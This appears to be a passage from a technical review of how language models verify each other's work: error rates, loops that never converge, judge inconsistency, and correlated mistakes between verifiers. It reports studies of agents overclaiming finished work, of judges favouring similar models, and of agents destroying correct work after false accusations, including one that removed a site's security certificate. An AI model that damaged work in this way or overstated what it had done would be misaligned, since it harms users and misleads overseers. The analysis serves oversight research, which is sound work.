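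The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and this measurement, so some of the gain may reflect its own scoring biases. The training apparently made the criticisms more truthful, but the accuracy of the proof scores did not change, so the gain is not evidence of fewer false rejections.

Shao and colleagues also used these checks to label new proofs, with a procedure that guards more directly against false rejection. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and several meta-verifier assessments checked each analysis that reported a problem. A proof received a low score only if enough analyses gave it that score and a majority of assessments confirmed each one. If the assessments confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof was labelled correct. The system discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert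 judgement but give no error rate.

### Why some verifiers are strict and others lenient

These results seem to conflict with those of Jain and colleagues, whose models approved most of the invalid comments on student programs.

| Study | Work under review | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Comments on student programs | over 75% for most models | under 4% for most models |
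| Jin and Chen, verdict only | Short Python programs | 11.5% | 41.9% |
| Farrag, verdict only, adjudicated labels | Short Python and Java programs | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Mahmud, 11 of 12 models | Hardware modules | 0% to 3.5% | 1.8% to 58.8% |

Newer models can't be the main explanation, because GPT-4.1 was strict in one study and lenient in another. It approved only 1.8% of Mahmud's buggy modules. In the student study, even the strictest model approved 46.5% of the invalid comments, so GPT-4.1 must have approved at least that many. GPT-4o was also lenient with comments and strict with Python programs.

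Label errors are unlikely to explain the gap either. Farrag's audit gives reason to recheck the comments labeled invalid that all 14 models approved, about 26% of the total labeled invalid. But even if all of those comments were valid, a model that approved 75% of the comments labeled invalid would still have approved about 66% of the rest.

The task probably matters more. A verifier can reject a program by finding just one input that gives the wrong result, but to reject a comment, which can be partly right, it has to work out what the student's program does, whether the diagnosis is right and whether the suggested repair would work.

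The prompts also differed. Jain and colleagues presented the comments as the work of a teaching assistant and included an example of a comment judged valid. Mahmud warned models not to assume that code works just because its syntax is valid. Jin and Chen told models they were senior engineers specialising in code review, and Farrag kept that instruction.

The strict verifiers may also have faced easier faults. On 42 hardware designs for which Mahmud had both real and artificial bugs, the 12 models missed 5.6% of the real bugs and 1.8% of the artificial ones. Most of the real bugs came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of models, and newer generators may make subtler mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a stronger one. The same verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems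 and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, so verifiers may both miss more faults and reject more correct answers when the work is harder.

None of these studies separated the effect of the task from the effect of the prompt. To do that, a study would have to give the same models both programs and comments to review, use each kind of prompt with both, and draw the faults from current generators.

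## Why rejection and revision can go on without end

A loop is in perpetual disagreement when rejection and revision continue without approaching an approval that either model would stand by. Five rejections in a row may be a sign of this, or the work may have had five faults. Suppose a verifier keeps rejecting the averaging function because it doesn't skip words mixed in with the numbers, which the task didn't require. The verifier might approve a version without that feature on the sixth attempt, then reject the same version if it reviewed it again. The loop would have ended by luck, with the two models still disagreeing about what the function should do.

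### Loops that resemble perpetual disagreement

A review loop that is slowly making progress can appear to make none for a long time. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol that changed 189 files in a program of 717,725 lines, with no human reading the code. Fresh sessions of the agent then compared the code with a written specification and corrected whatever departed from it. Over 17 passes, they made 10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0 and 0 corrections.

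The number of corrections fell from 82 in the first eight passes to 34 in the next seven. The 15th pass still made as many as the first, so an observer comparing only those two could have concluded that the loop was making no progress. Abenhaïm stopped after two clean passes in a row. The specification did not change during these passes, so all the sessions were working towards the same target. The counts don't show whether any correction undid an earlier one, and a clean pass may have missed remaining faults. Abenhaïm, who also built the program, saw no bugs in about thirty later sessions of use.

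Repetition isn't a reliable sign of failure either. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) classified the failures of investigating agents with MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures from the University of California, Berkeley. The paper lists repeated steps at 15.7% and not knowing when to stop at 12.4%, probably as shares of all recorded failures. But one model, Gemini-3-Flash, repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones.

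A program can also keep running because nobody gave it a way to stop. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. Their scanner reported 74, and they confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects. One loop added each web search request from the model to a growing message history and called the model again, ending only if a reply contained no such request.

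That loop can occur without a verifier or any disagreement. The scan excludes "purely semantic no-progress behavior", meaning loops that run within their limits but get nowhere, so its count doesn't measure how often models disagree endlessly. A round limit would repair all 68 loops, but in a disputed review it would stop the argument without resolving it. The scan also identified loops that could run forever without observing any that did.

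Two agents can also go on exchanging messages for days without disagreeing. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) told two agents on a chat server to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. After nine days and about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the agents were still talking and had begun designing a coordination protocol together. They were following their instructions and had no work to review. The researchers got the idea from an earlier runaway conversation, in which a user turned out to have been prompting the agents every few messages.

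Reviews of real code seldom last that long. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), between 85.2% and 86.7% of the review conversations that AI agents started ended with the agent's first review. This is weak evidence of agreement because people can ignore a review, which a generator can't do in a loop that requires approval.

Finally, the verifier may be right and the generator may not revise. If the generator keeps returning the one-line function and arguing that nobody will ever pass in an empty list, the verifier should keep rejecting it. A known two-line change would end this standoff. It differs from perpetual disagreement, in which the generator keeps revising but the revisions don't help.

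### Standards that no draft can meet

If the verifier's checklist requires the averaging function to always return a number, but the task requires it to return `None` for an empty list, no draft can satisfy both. A verifier that enforces both will reject every draft and give an accurate reason each time, and the generator may alternate between returning `None` and returning 0 until the rounds run out. A better model in either role could at most point out the contradiction. Similarly, Cahyono's agents had a rule that required logs too long to send, so they could obey it only by rejecting everything.

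An invented requirement can have the same effect even though the generator could meet it. The generator could easily make the function skip words, but the loop would then end with a function the user didn't ask for. If the generator keeps to the task and the verifier keeps to its own reading of it, further rounds add nothing, because the models disagree about what the user wants and neither can find out.

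The verifier can also require evidence the generator cannot supply. For example, it might refuse to approve the function without a record of the function running in a product that has not launched yet.

### Standards that change between rounds

A verifier might reject the first draft of the function because an empty list should return `None`. When the generator adds the guard, the verifier objects that `None` hides mistakes and asks for an error message instead. The generator complies, but the verifier then rereads the task and asks for `None` again, so each revision resolves the previous objection and leads to another.

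The blog post *The Verifier Loop That Couldn't Converge* (tianpan.co) argues that a verifier's judgement may vary by chance, with model updates, or with the growing record of earlier drafts and comments that it reads each time, but that designers tend to treat the verifier as a fixed test. The post offers no measurements, but several studies have measured the chance variation by repeating the same judgement.

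In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare each pair of answers ten times with the randomness setting at zero, which many users expect to make results repeatable. On one benchmark, the share of verdicts that changed between runs ranged from 0.13% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5–10% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5% of its verdicts on the two pairwise benchmarks, and about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a smaller test with 29 questions, found that two judges changed about 14% of their verdicts, and that one of them changed 56% on a single reasoning question.

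Other judges are more consistent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 decide eight times whether each of 774 agents had admitted that its work was incomplete, failed to mention it, or claimed to have finished. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most of the splits (43 of 69) were between the last two categories, which is a fine distinction. In Mahmud's hardware tests, too, three models gave the same verdict all five times on more than 90% of modules. Inconsistency seems to depend on the judge and on how close the case is. Both sets of pairwise comparisons may include many near-ties that a pass-or-fail review would not.

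A loop keeps going when the verifier's reasons for rejection keep changing, and none of these studies counted such changes. The verifier that required `None`, then an error message, then `None` again returned the same verdict three times, so it would score as perfectly consistent. A verdict that wavers would end the loop, because sooner or later it will be an approval.

### A new objection to every draft

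The verifier may also keep finding new things to improve without reversing itself. Once the averaging function works, the verifier requests a clearer variable name, then documentation, then a note on which types of numbers the function accepts. All these requests may be reasonable, and the generator can meet each one in a single revision. But if any objection leads to rejection, the loop ends only when the verifier has nothing left to suggest.

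Qiu and Gill built a strict version of this rule into the instructions for *Adversarial Review*. The work is finished only if the reviewer finds no flaws on its first pass and the critic agrees immediately. The idea is that work which needed any discussion is not yet obviously good. As a side effect, a mistaken objection adds a round even when the critic refutes it. The final review then lists no flaws, so the main agent has nothing to fix, but the instructions still call for a new version and a new review.

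Suppose a loop follows such a rule, and its reviewer has an independent 10% chance of making each of ten kinds of minor complaint about a sound draft. The reviewer will make no complaints in 0.9^10, or about 35%, of its reviews. If the critic agrees at once with 80% of those, each review has a 28% chance of ending the loop, and a sound draft needs between three and four reviews on average. This is wasteful, but the loop does eventually end. It would never end if the reviewer's prompt led it to report at least one problem every time.

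### Faults that stay or come back

Some faults are too hard for the generator to fix. If the verifier reports that the averaging function crashes on an empty list, a weak generator might add a check for `None`, which doesn't catch an empty list. It might then rearrange the arithmetic, and the function would still divide by zero. As in the standoff, the verifier is right every time, but here the generator is trying to comply, and each new draft looks like an attempt at progress.

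In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) measured how often models corrected a wrong answer after a single unhelpful rejection, such as a remark that the answer didn't look right. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4o corrected 15.2% of its wrong answers and o4-mini 6.9%. On WinoGrande, whose questions have only two options, they corrected 69.6% and 66.2%. A model that gives up a wrong answer to a two-option question has only the right one left, but a model that doesn't know the answer to a SimpleQA question can keep guessing.

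In other cases the generator can repair every fault on its own but not all of them together. Suppose it responds to the empty-list crash with this version:

```
def average(numbers):
    total = sum(numbers)
    if not total:
        return None
    return total / len(numbers)
```

An empty list adds up to zero, so the function now correctly returns `None` for it. But −1 and 1 also add up to zero, so the function returns `None` for them when it should return 0. The verifier reports this, the generator removes the check, and the crash returns. If the verifier reports only the latest fault each time, the two models can repeat these two rounds indefinitely, even though testing for an empty list would fix both faults.

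Ming and colleagues observed this back-and-forth over four rounds with a judge that objected to every answer. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 fell and rose in alternate rounds, and one of their most frequent patterns was right, wrong, right, wrong, right. The reasoning model o4-mini was much steadier, and its five most common patterns did not include this one. All the models date from April 2025 or earlier. Because a judge that never approves guarantees an endless exchange, the experiment shows only the generator's half of the problem, which is that some models abandon their current answer every time it is rejected.

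Agreement can be equally short-lived. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer 17, 17 and 13. After they read each other's reasoning, their answers become 13, 17 and 13. The majority is now right, but a system that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17.

Some models change their answers far more often than others. On 100 general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1-8B changed 64 of its answers after such an exchange, while DeepSeek-R1 changed one. Llama's accuracy rose from 43% to 79%, so many of its changes were improvements. As with repeated steps, a changed answer alone doesn't show whether a loop is still making progress or going in circles.

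### Correct work under false criticism

A false rejection can start a disagreement by making good work worse. In Ming and colleagues' tests, one baseless criticism from a judge reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 96.5% to 76.0%. When the judge backed its criticism with invented studies and statistics, accuracy fell to 54.6%. o4-mini's accuracy fell less, from about 98% to about 93% and 95% respectively. The models were told to revise only if the criticism was justified.

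*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent benchmark, CAVE-BENCH, which tests whether agents will damage finished work. It has 365 tasks in six domains. In each task, the agent's work is correct at the start or becomes correct during the run, and then a message or file falsely blames the work for a problem. The agent can find the history and reasons behind the work, but the fact that would disprove the accusation is in an outside system it can't reach. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

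In one task, a manager blames a website's approved security certificate for an error and asks the agent to fix the error. There is no replacement certificate, so removing the current one would end encrypted access to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised this but removed the certificate anyway. Three other models kept the certificate and asked the provider to check it.

Mao and colleagues measured damage by replaying a fixed set of events on the final result, such as 60 connections to that website, and counted a run as damaging if any event failed. They tested 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The share of damaging runs ranged from 12.50% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. It was 19.66% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.20% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

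Models sometimes damaged the work even after finding evidence in its favour. Claude Opus 5 had already cited such evidence in 59% of the runs in which it did damage. Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then acted on it, as Qwen-3.5-9B did in 95% of its damaging runs. These two percentages are less certain than the damage rates because another model labelled the transcripts, and its labels matched those of experts in 85% to 88% of the runs checked.

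Agents were 7 percentage points less likely to use evidence to defend work they had just completed and verified than to defend work inherited from an earlier session. However, the average damage to the fresh work was about a point lower, so it was not worse off overall.

The accuser in these tasks was a colleague, a manager or a file in the project, never a verifier paired with the agent. In most reviews, the generator can also check at least some of the verifier's claims, for example by running the averaging function on an empty list. The damage rates therefore can't be read as rates for review loops. The tests do show how a loop could go wrong when the generator can't check a claim. Suppose the verifier wrongly insists that the product using the averaging function sends `None`, never an empty list, when it has no numbers. The generator replaces the correct guard with a test for `None`,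 and the function crashes on an empty list again. The next rejection may then be justified, although the original one was not.

Mao and colleagues also told agents not to undo verified work without new evidence that the agents could check themselves. This reduced the share of damaging runs from 41.89% to 13.15% for two models, each tested in four agent programs. Every accusation in the benchmark was false, so the test could not measure how often the rule would block a needed correction.

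### Feedback on an old draft

Disagreement can also arise from timing. If the generator keeps revising while the verifier reads an earlier draft, the verifier's comments may point out problems the generator has already fixed, and the generator may then correct the same thing twice.

Suppose the documentation for the averaging function is 20 words over its target length. If *e*ₜ is the excess in draft *t* and each revision removes a fraction *k* of it, then

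*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ − *k* × *e*ₜ = (1 − *k*) × *e*ₜ.

The excess shrinks towards zero whenever 1 − *k* lies between −1 and 1, so the length settles for any *k* between 0 and 2. If *k* is between 1 and 2, the generator cuts too much and then adds too much, but by less each time.

If the comments refer to the draft before the current one, the rule becomes

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ − *k* × *e*ₜ₋₁.

A solution in which the excess is multiplied by a constant *z* each round must satisfy *z*² − *z* + *k* = 0. When *k* is above 1/4, both values of *z* are complex numbers of size √*k*, so the excess swings between positive and negative, and the swings shrink only if *k* is below 1.

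| Draft | Feedback on the current draft, *k* = 1.2 | On the previous draft, *k* = 0.5 | On the previous draft, *k* = 1 | On the previous draft, *k* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | −4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | −4 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0 | −20 | −28 |
| 5 | 0 | −5 | −20 | −23 |
| 6 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | −2.5 | 20 | 38 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 26 |

The entries are words above or below the target, rounded. With delayed feedback, correcting the full error (*k* = 1) makes the length repeat every six drafts forever, and correcting slightly more (*k* = 1.2) makes the swings grow. With up-to-date feedback, the length settles almost immediately at *k* = 1.2. Longer delays require smaller corrections. For the length to settle, *k* must be below 0.618 when the feedback is two drafts old and below about 0.285 when it is five drafts old.

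These limits come from *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026), which analyses a network of agents that move towards each other's beliefs while a delayed correction pulls them towards the truth. Itkin stated in the June 2026 version, *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, that experiments on five open models "confirm the predicted dose-delay oscillations", but makes a much weaker claim in the September revision.

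In those experiments, agents estimated the answers to eight numerical questions. A program that knew the right answers calculated each correction, and the prompt told the agents to follow it. With *k* = 0.5 and feedback five rounds old, estimates swung past the right answer in both directions in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. With current feedback, they did so in at most 4% of runs. The program produced the oscillation and the models passed it on, so the result doesn't show that a model acting as verifier would cause one.

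In a larger test that came closer to ordinary checking, one model played both the agents and the verifier on 400 factual questions, with feedback that was either current or five rounds old. Itkin could not determine whether the delay made the errors more or less variable, mainly because the agents declined to answer so often. The earlier version had also reported that checking against facts removed the oscillation, but the revision no longer supports that.

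The mathematics is exact for quantities such as length, where an error has a size and a direction. A missing guard has neither, and nobody has measured the fraction *k* by which a generator responds to criticism. The mathematical model is most useful as a warning about systems in which several reviewers comment on a draft while the generator is still changing it. This kind of delay does not occur if the generator waits for each verdict and the verifier reads only the latest draft.

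## Whether a different model makes an independent verifier

If a verifier keeps missing the generator's faults, an obvious remedy is to replace it with a different model. Another company's model may catch the empty-list case in the averaging function that the first verifier missed. The replacement helps less if the two models tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

### What independence requires

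Two checkers make independent errors if learning that one missed a fault doesn't change the chance that the other missed it too. The chance that both miss it is then the product of their miss rates. If each checker misses 20% of faults, both will miss the same fault 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

Building the checkers separately is not enough to make their errors independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why for systems in which several versions of a program run side by side and vote on the output. In their model the versions come from a large population of programmers, and θ(*x*) is the share of that population whose program fails on input *x*. For checkers, θ(*x*) becomes the chance that a randomly chosen checker misses the fault in case *x*. Two checkers chosen separately both miss it with probability θ(*x*)². The average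 over all cases is

P(both miss) = mean of θ(*x*)² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard, so only then do separately built checkers fail independently. With the average miss rate fixed at 20%, the result depends entirely on how the difficulty is spread:

| How often a checker misses each fault | Both checkers miss | Second checker misses, given that the first did |
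|---|---|---|
| Every fault 20% of the time | 4% | 20% |
| Half of the faults 40% of the time, the rest never | 8% | 40% |
| A fifth of the faults always, the rest never | 20% | 100% |

In the middle row, neither checker has seen the other's work or learned from it. Their misses overlap because the same faults are hard for both to detect. A third checker from the same population would reduce joint misses to 3.2%, four times the 0.8% expected if misses were independent. In the last row, adding checkers does not reduce joint misses.

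Checkers that work differently can do better. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to versions developed by different methods and shows that diverse methods make joint failure less likely. If the two checkers have difficulty functions θ₁ and θ₂, a covariance replaces the variance:

P(both miss) = mean of θ₁ × mean of θ₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

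Suppose one checker misses 40% of the faults in half of the cases and none in the other half, and its partner has the opposite weakness. Each still misses 20% overall, but they never miss the same fault, so together they do better than independent checkers would. The same formula describes a generator and a verifier, with θ₁ as the chance that the generator introduces a fault and θ₂ as the chance that the verifier would overlook it. A verifier from another company is therefore most useful if the tasks that are hard for it are different from those that are hard for the generator.

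### Programs written separately

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested independence with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and was then run on a million more.

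Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed. Joint failures often involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them all.

Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because the arithmetic had limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot 180. Knight and Leveson concluded, for this one application, that calculations assuming independence can overstate the reliability of using multiple versions of a program.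 They did not argue that multiple versions are useless.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would probably do little to reduce the faults that cause correlated failures. Giving two copies of a model slightly different prompts is a similar kind of variation.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in 2026 with coding agents from five vendors (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). The agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 in each of three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test.

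| Authors and language | Joint failures expected under independence, per million tests | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed together less often than the students' did, but much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The three observed counts are nearly equal, as they would be if the agents' programs failed on the same inputs in every language. All the programs also shared one specification, and according to Shape of Code, there is no known published study of how many common faults a shared specification causes. A review loop has the same problem whenever the generator and verifier read the same task description.

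### How alike models' mistakes are

Counting how often two models agree is a poor measure of similarity, because good models agree mostly by being right. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. An older measure called error consistency subtracts this expected overlap:

similarity = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

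If the two models in fact match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines the measure for multiple-choice questions. Its version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. A score of zero still means the models agree no more than independent models would. Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

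*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler test on two public leaderboards. It measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

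Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but models from different companies could also make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the analysis accounted for whether they came from the same company. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a company added 2.2 percentage points to a pair's agreement on errors, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added 5.5. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 points and accuracy added about 1.4.

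Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this pattern. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error, and such questions make up a larger part of an accurate model's apparent mistakes. Multiple-choice questions may also contain one especially tempting wrong option, which open-ended work does not.

Most of the similarity may arise because the same questions are hard for all the models, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a working paper, measured a median CAPA of 0.498 between models on 27,842 questions. After it adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the median remaining correlation between their errors was −0.018. The two measures are not strictly comparable, and a later test of ten models found a small positive correlation across families. The groups of models that failed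 on the same questions hardly matched the companies that made them.

If Zinner is right, models from different companies share few mistakes beyond those explained by the difficulty of the questions. Both models would still miss a fault that nearly every model finds hard to detect, and changing the vendor wouldn't remove this main cause of shared mistakes.

### Two models judging the same claims

The studies of multiple-choice answers compare models as test-takers. In November 2026, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied them as checkers, by having pairs of models judge whether the same claims were true. They used 15 open-weight models from five families and measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept. If the models' false acceptance rates are *a*₁ and *a*₂ and the correlation between their errors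 is ρ, then

false agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + ρ × √[*a*₁(1 − *a*₁)] × √[*a*₂(1 − *a*₂)].

This is the earlier result in another form. When half of the faults are missed 40% of the time and the rest are never missed, ρ is 0.25, and the formula gives 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.08, or 8%.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether models that give the same wrong verdict still differ internally. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Replacing the models' written answers with probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. This was because the probes were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 compared with 0.25).

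Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but barely changed false agreement. The comparison used two types of probe:

| Type of probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

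By the formula, two checkers that each accept 20% of false claims, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.36, will both accept 9.8% of false claims. Choosing a second checker from another family might reduce the correlation to 0.26 and false agreement to 8.2%. Choosing one that accepts only 10% of false claims would reduce false agreement to 6.3%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36. In the study, false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so the family mattered much less than which particular models were paired.

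The correlations are close to the 0.3 that Han assumed for repeated checks, but both models were judging claims that neither had written. In a review loop, one model judges another's work, and any faults left in it are ones the generator failed to notice. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated in that case.

#### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without that knowledge, by asking about each claim and its opposite separately. A model might accept both "the function returns `None` for an empty list" and "the function does not return `None` for an empty list". One of these claims must be false, so two models that each accept both share an error.

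Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the contradictions show a false agreement rate of at least 6%, while the actual rate is 10%. The method misses the other four errors because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one does not contradict itself. With a correction for a tendency to say yes, the method detected 30% to 78% of shared errors in the models' written answers. It will detect fewer in models that rarely contradict themselves, even if they are often wrong.

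Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal activity. Given one true and one false claim that both models had accepted, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claims, compared with 50% for guessing. On new datasets, it did so 64% to 66% of the time.

### Checking within and across families

Lu and colleagues compared three arrangements, in which a model checked its own answers (self-verification), those of other models in its family, or those of models from other families. The main comparison covered 21 of their 37 models, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, on nine sets of problems ranging from Sudoku to specialist science questions. The verifier received the problem and the answer, reasoned about them, and judged whether the answer was correct.

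The verifier gain is the improvement from keeping only the answers a verifier approves. On average, it was smallest when models verified their own answers, somewhat larger when the verifier was another model from the same family, and largest when the verifier came from a different family. The 2025 paper charts these gains without giving the numbers. In a separate test with 12 of the models, the researchers had each generator try again until the verifier approved, up to ten times. The measured improvements tracked the predicted gains, and more closely with ten attempts than with three.

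Models that were better at solving problems did not benefit more from checking themselves. They were more likely than weaker models to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to approve those from other families. Self-verification brought almost no gain for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families in the study.

One explanation is that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a mistake survives such a check, the model has probably already accepted it, so asking it to check again adds little. The phrases don't prove that a model is checking anything, and four model families are too few to establish the cause.

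Comparing models before and after training for reasoning gave a similar result. The training improved the Qwen models' problem solving by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also made them better at checking answers from other model families, but more likely to approve their own wrong answers.

#### Similar solutions

A model's family is only a rough guide to how much it resembles another model, so Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the text of the models' solutions was. Verifiers were more likely to accept wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, even when they came from different families. The gain from cross-family checking fell as this similarity rose.

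The advantage also depended on the task. Verification helped most with school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles. A completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to produce, but checking a factual answer takes roughly the same knowledge as giving it. On factual questions, a verifier from another family therefore helps only if it can answer some that the first model gets wrong.

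#### How much of the gain is due to independence

The three averages do not hold the generator fixed, so the benefit of using a verifier from another family is hard to isolate. A strong model's own answers leave little room for improvement, while many of the answers it checks from other families come from weaker models.

Suppose a verifier approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. If the generator is right 90% of the time, approved answers are right 97.6% of the time, a gain of 7.6 percentage points. If the generator is right only half the time, approved answers are right 81.8% of the time, a gain of 31.8 points. The second gain is about four times as large, even though the verifier is the same.

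The false acceptance rates are better evidence, because they count only wrong answers and don't depend directly on how many there are. They rose with a model's ability when it verified its own answers, and fell slightly when the verifier came from a different family. But a strong model's wrong answers may also be harder to recognise than a weak model's. Separating that effect from the effect of similarity between the models would require several verifiers to judge the same wrong answers.

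Self-verification can still work well if the verifier is strict enough. In An and colleagues' proof-writing loop, the same model wrote and checked the proofs, and experts accepted every proof it approved.

### Whether models favour their own answers

Self-preference is a tendency to rate one's own work more highly than equally good work by others. A model that gives its own answers higher scores doesn't necessarily have this tendency, because its answers may be better.

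Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B answers 60%. Model A then judges both sets of answers, approving 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, regardless of which model wrote them. It will approve 78% of its own answers and 66% of B's. The 12-point difference comes entirely from the quality of the answers. A would show self-preference only if it approved its own answers at a higher rate than equally good answers from B.

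Goel and colleagues addressed this objection by measuring accuracy separately. Without seeing the answer key, nine models judged the free-text answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 difficult questions. The same models had also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave an objective measure of their accuracy and of how similar their mistakes were to each judge's.

In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B rated a weaker model from its own family above a stronger one from another family. It judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

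Across all the models, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Once the analysis controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. Better answers therefore explain only part of the preference. The control is imperfect because a model's free-text answers may be better or worse than its multiple-choice score suggests.

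Shared errors alone can distort a judge's scores, even if the judge doesn't recognise or favour its own writing. Kim and colleagues used the answers of one model, the judge, as the key for marking other models mechanically. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It also lowered the scores of more accurate models, because the key marked their correct answers wrong on questions the judge had failed.

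Hiding the author's name might reduce favouritism, but it wouldn't correct errors that the generator and verifier share. If both wrongly treat zero divided by zero as zero in Python, the verifier will approve the unguarded averaging function, whoever wrote it. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and they don't show how much favouritism remains once a study accounts for shared mistakes.

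### What a panel adds

Adding more verifiers helps only to the extent that their votes differ. A standard statistical formula gives the number of independent votes that would be as informative, on average, as *K* correlated ones:

effective votes = *K* / [1 + (*K* − 1) × ρ].

Five votes with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.3 independent votes, and five with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04. The formula measures the precision of an average of the votes, so it is only a rough guide to majority verdicts.

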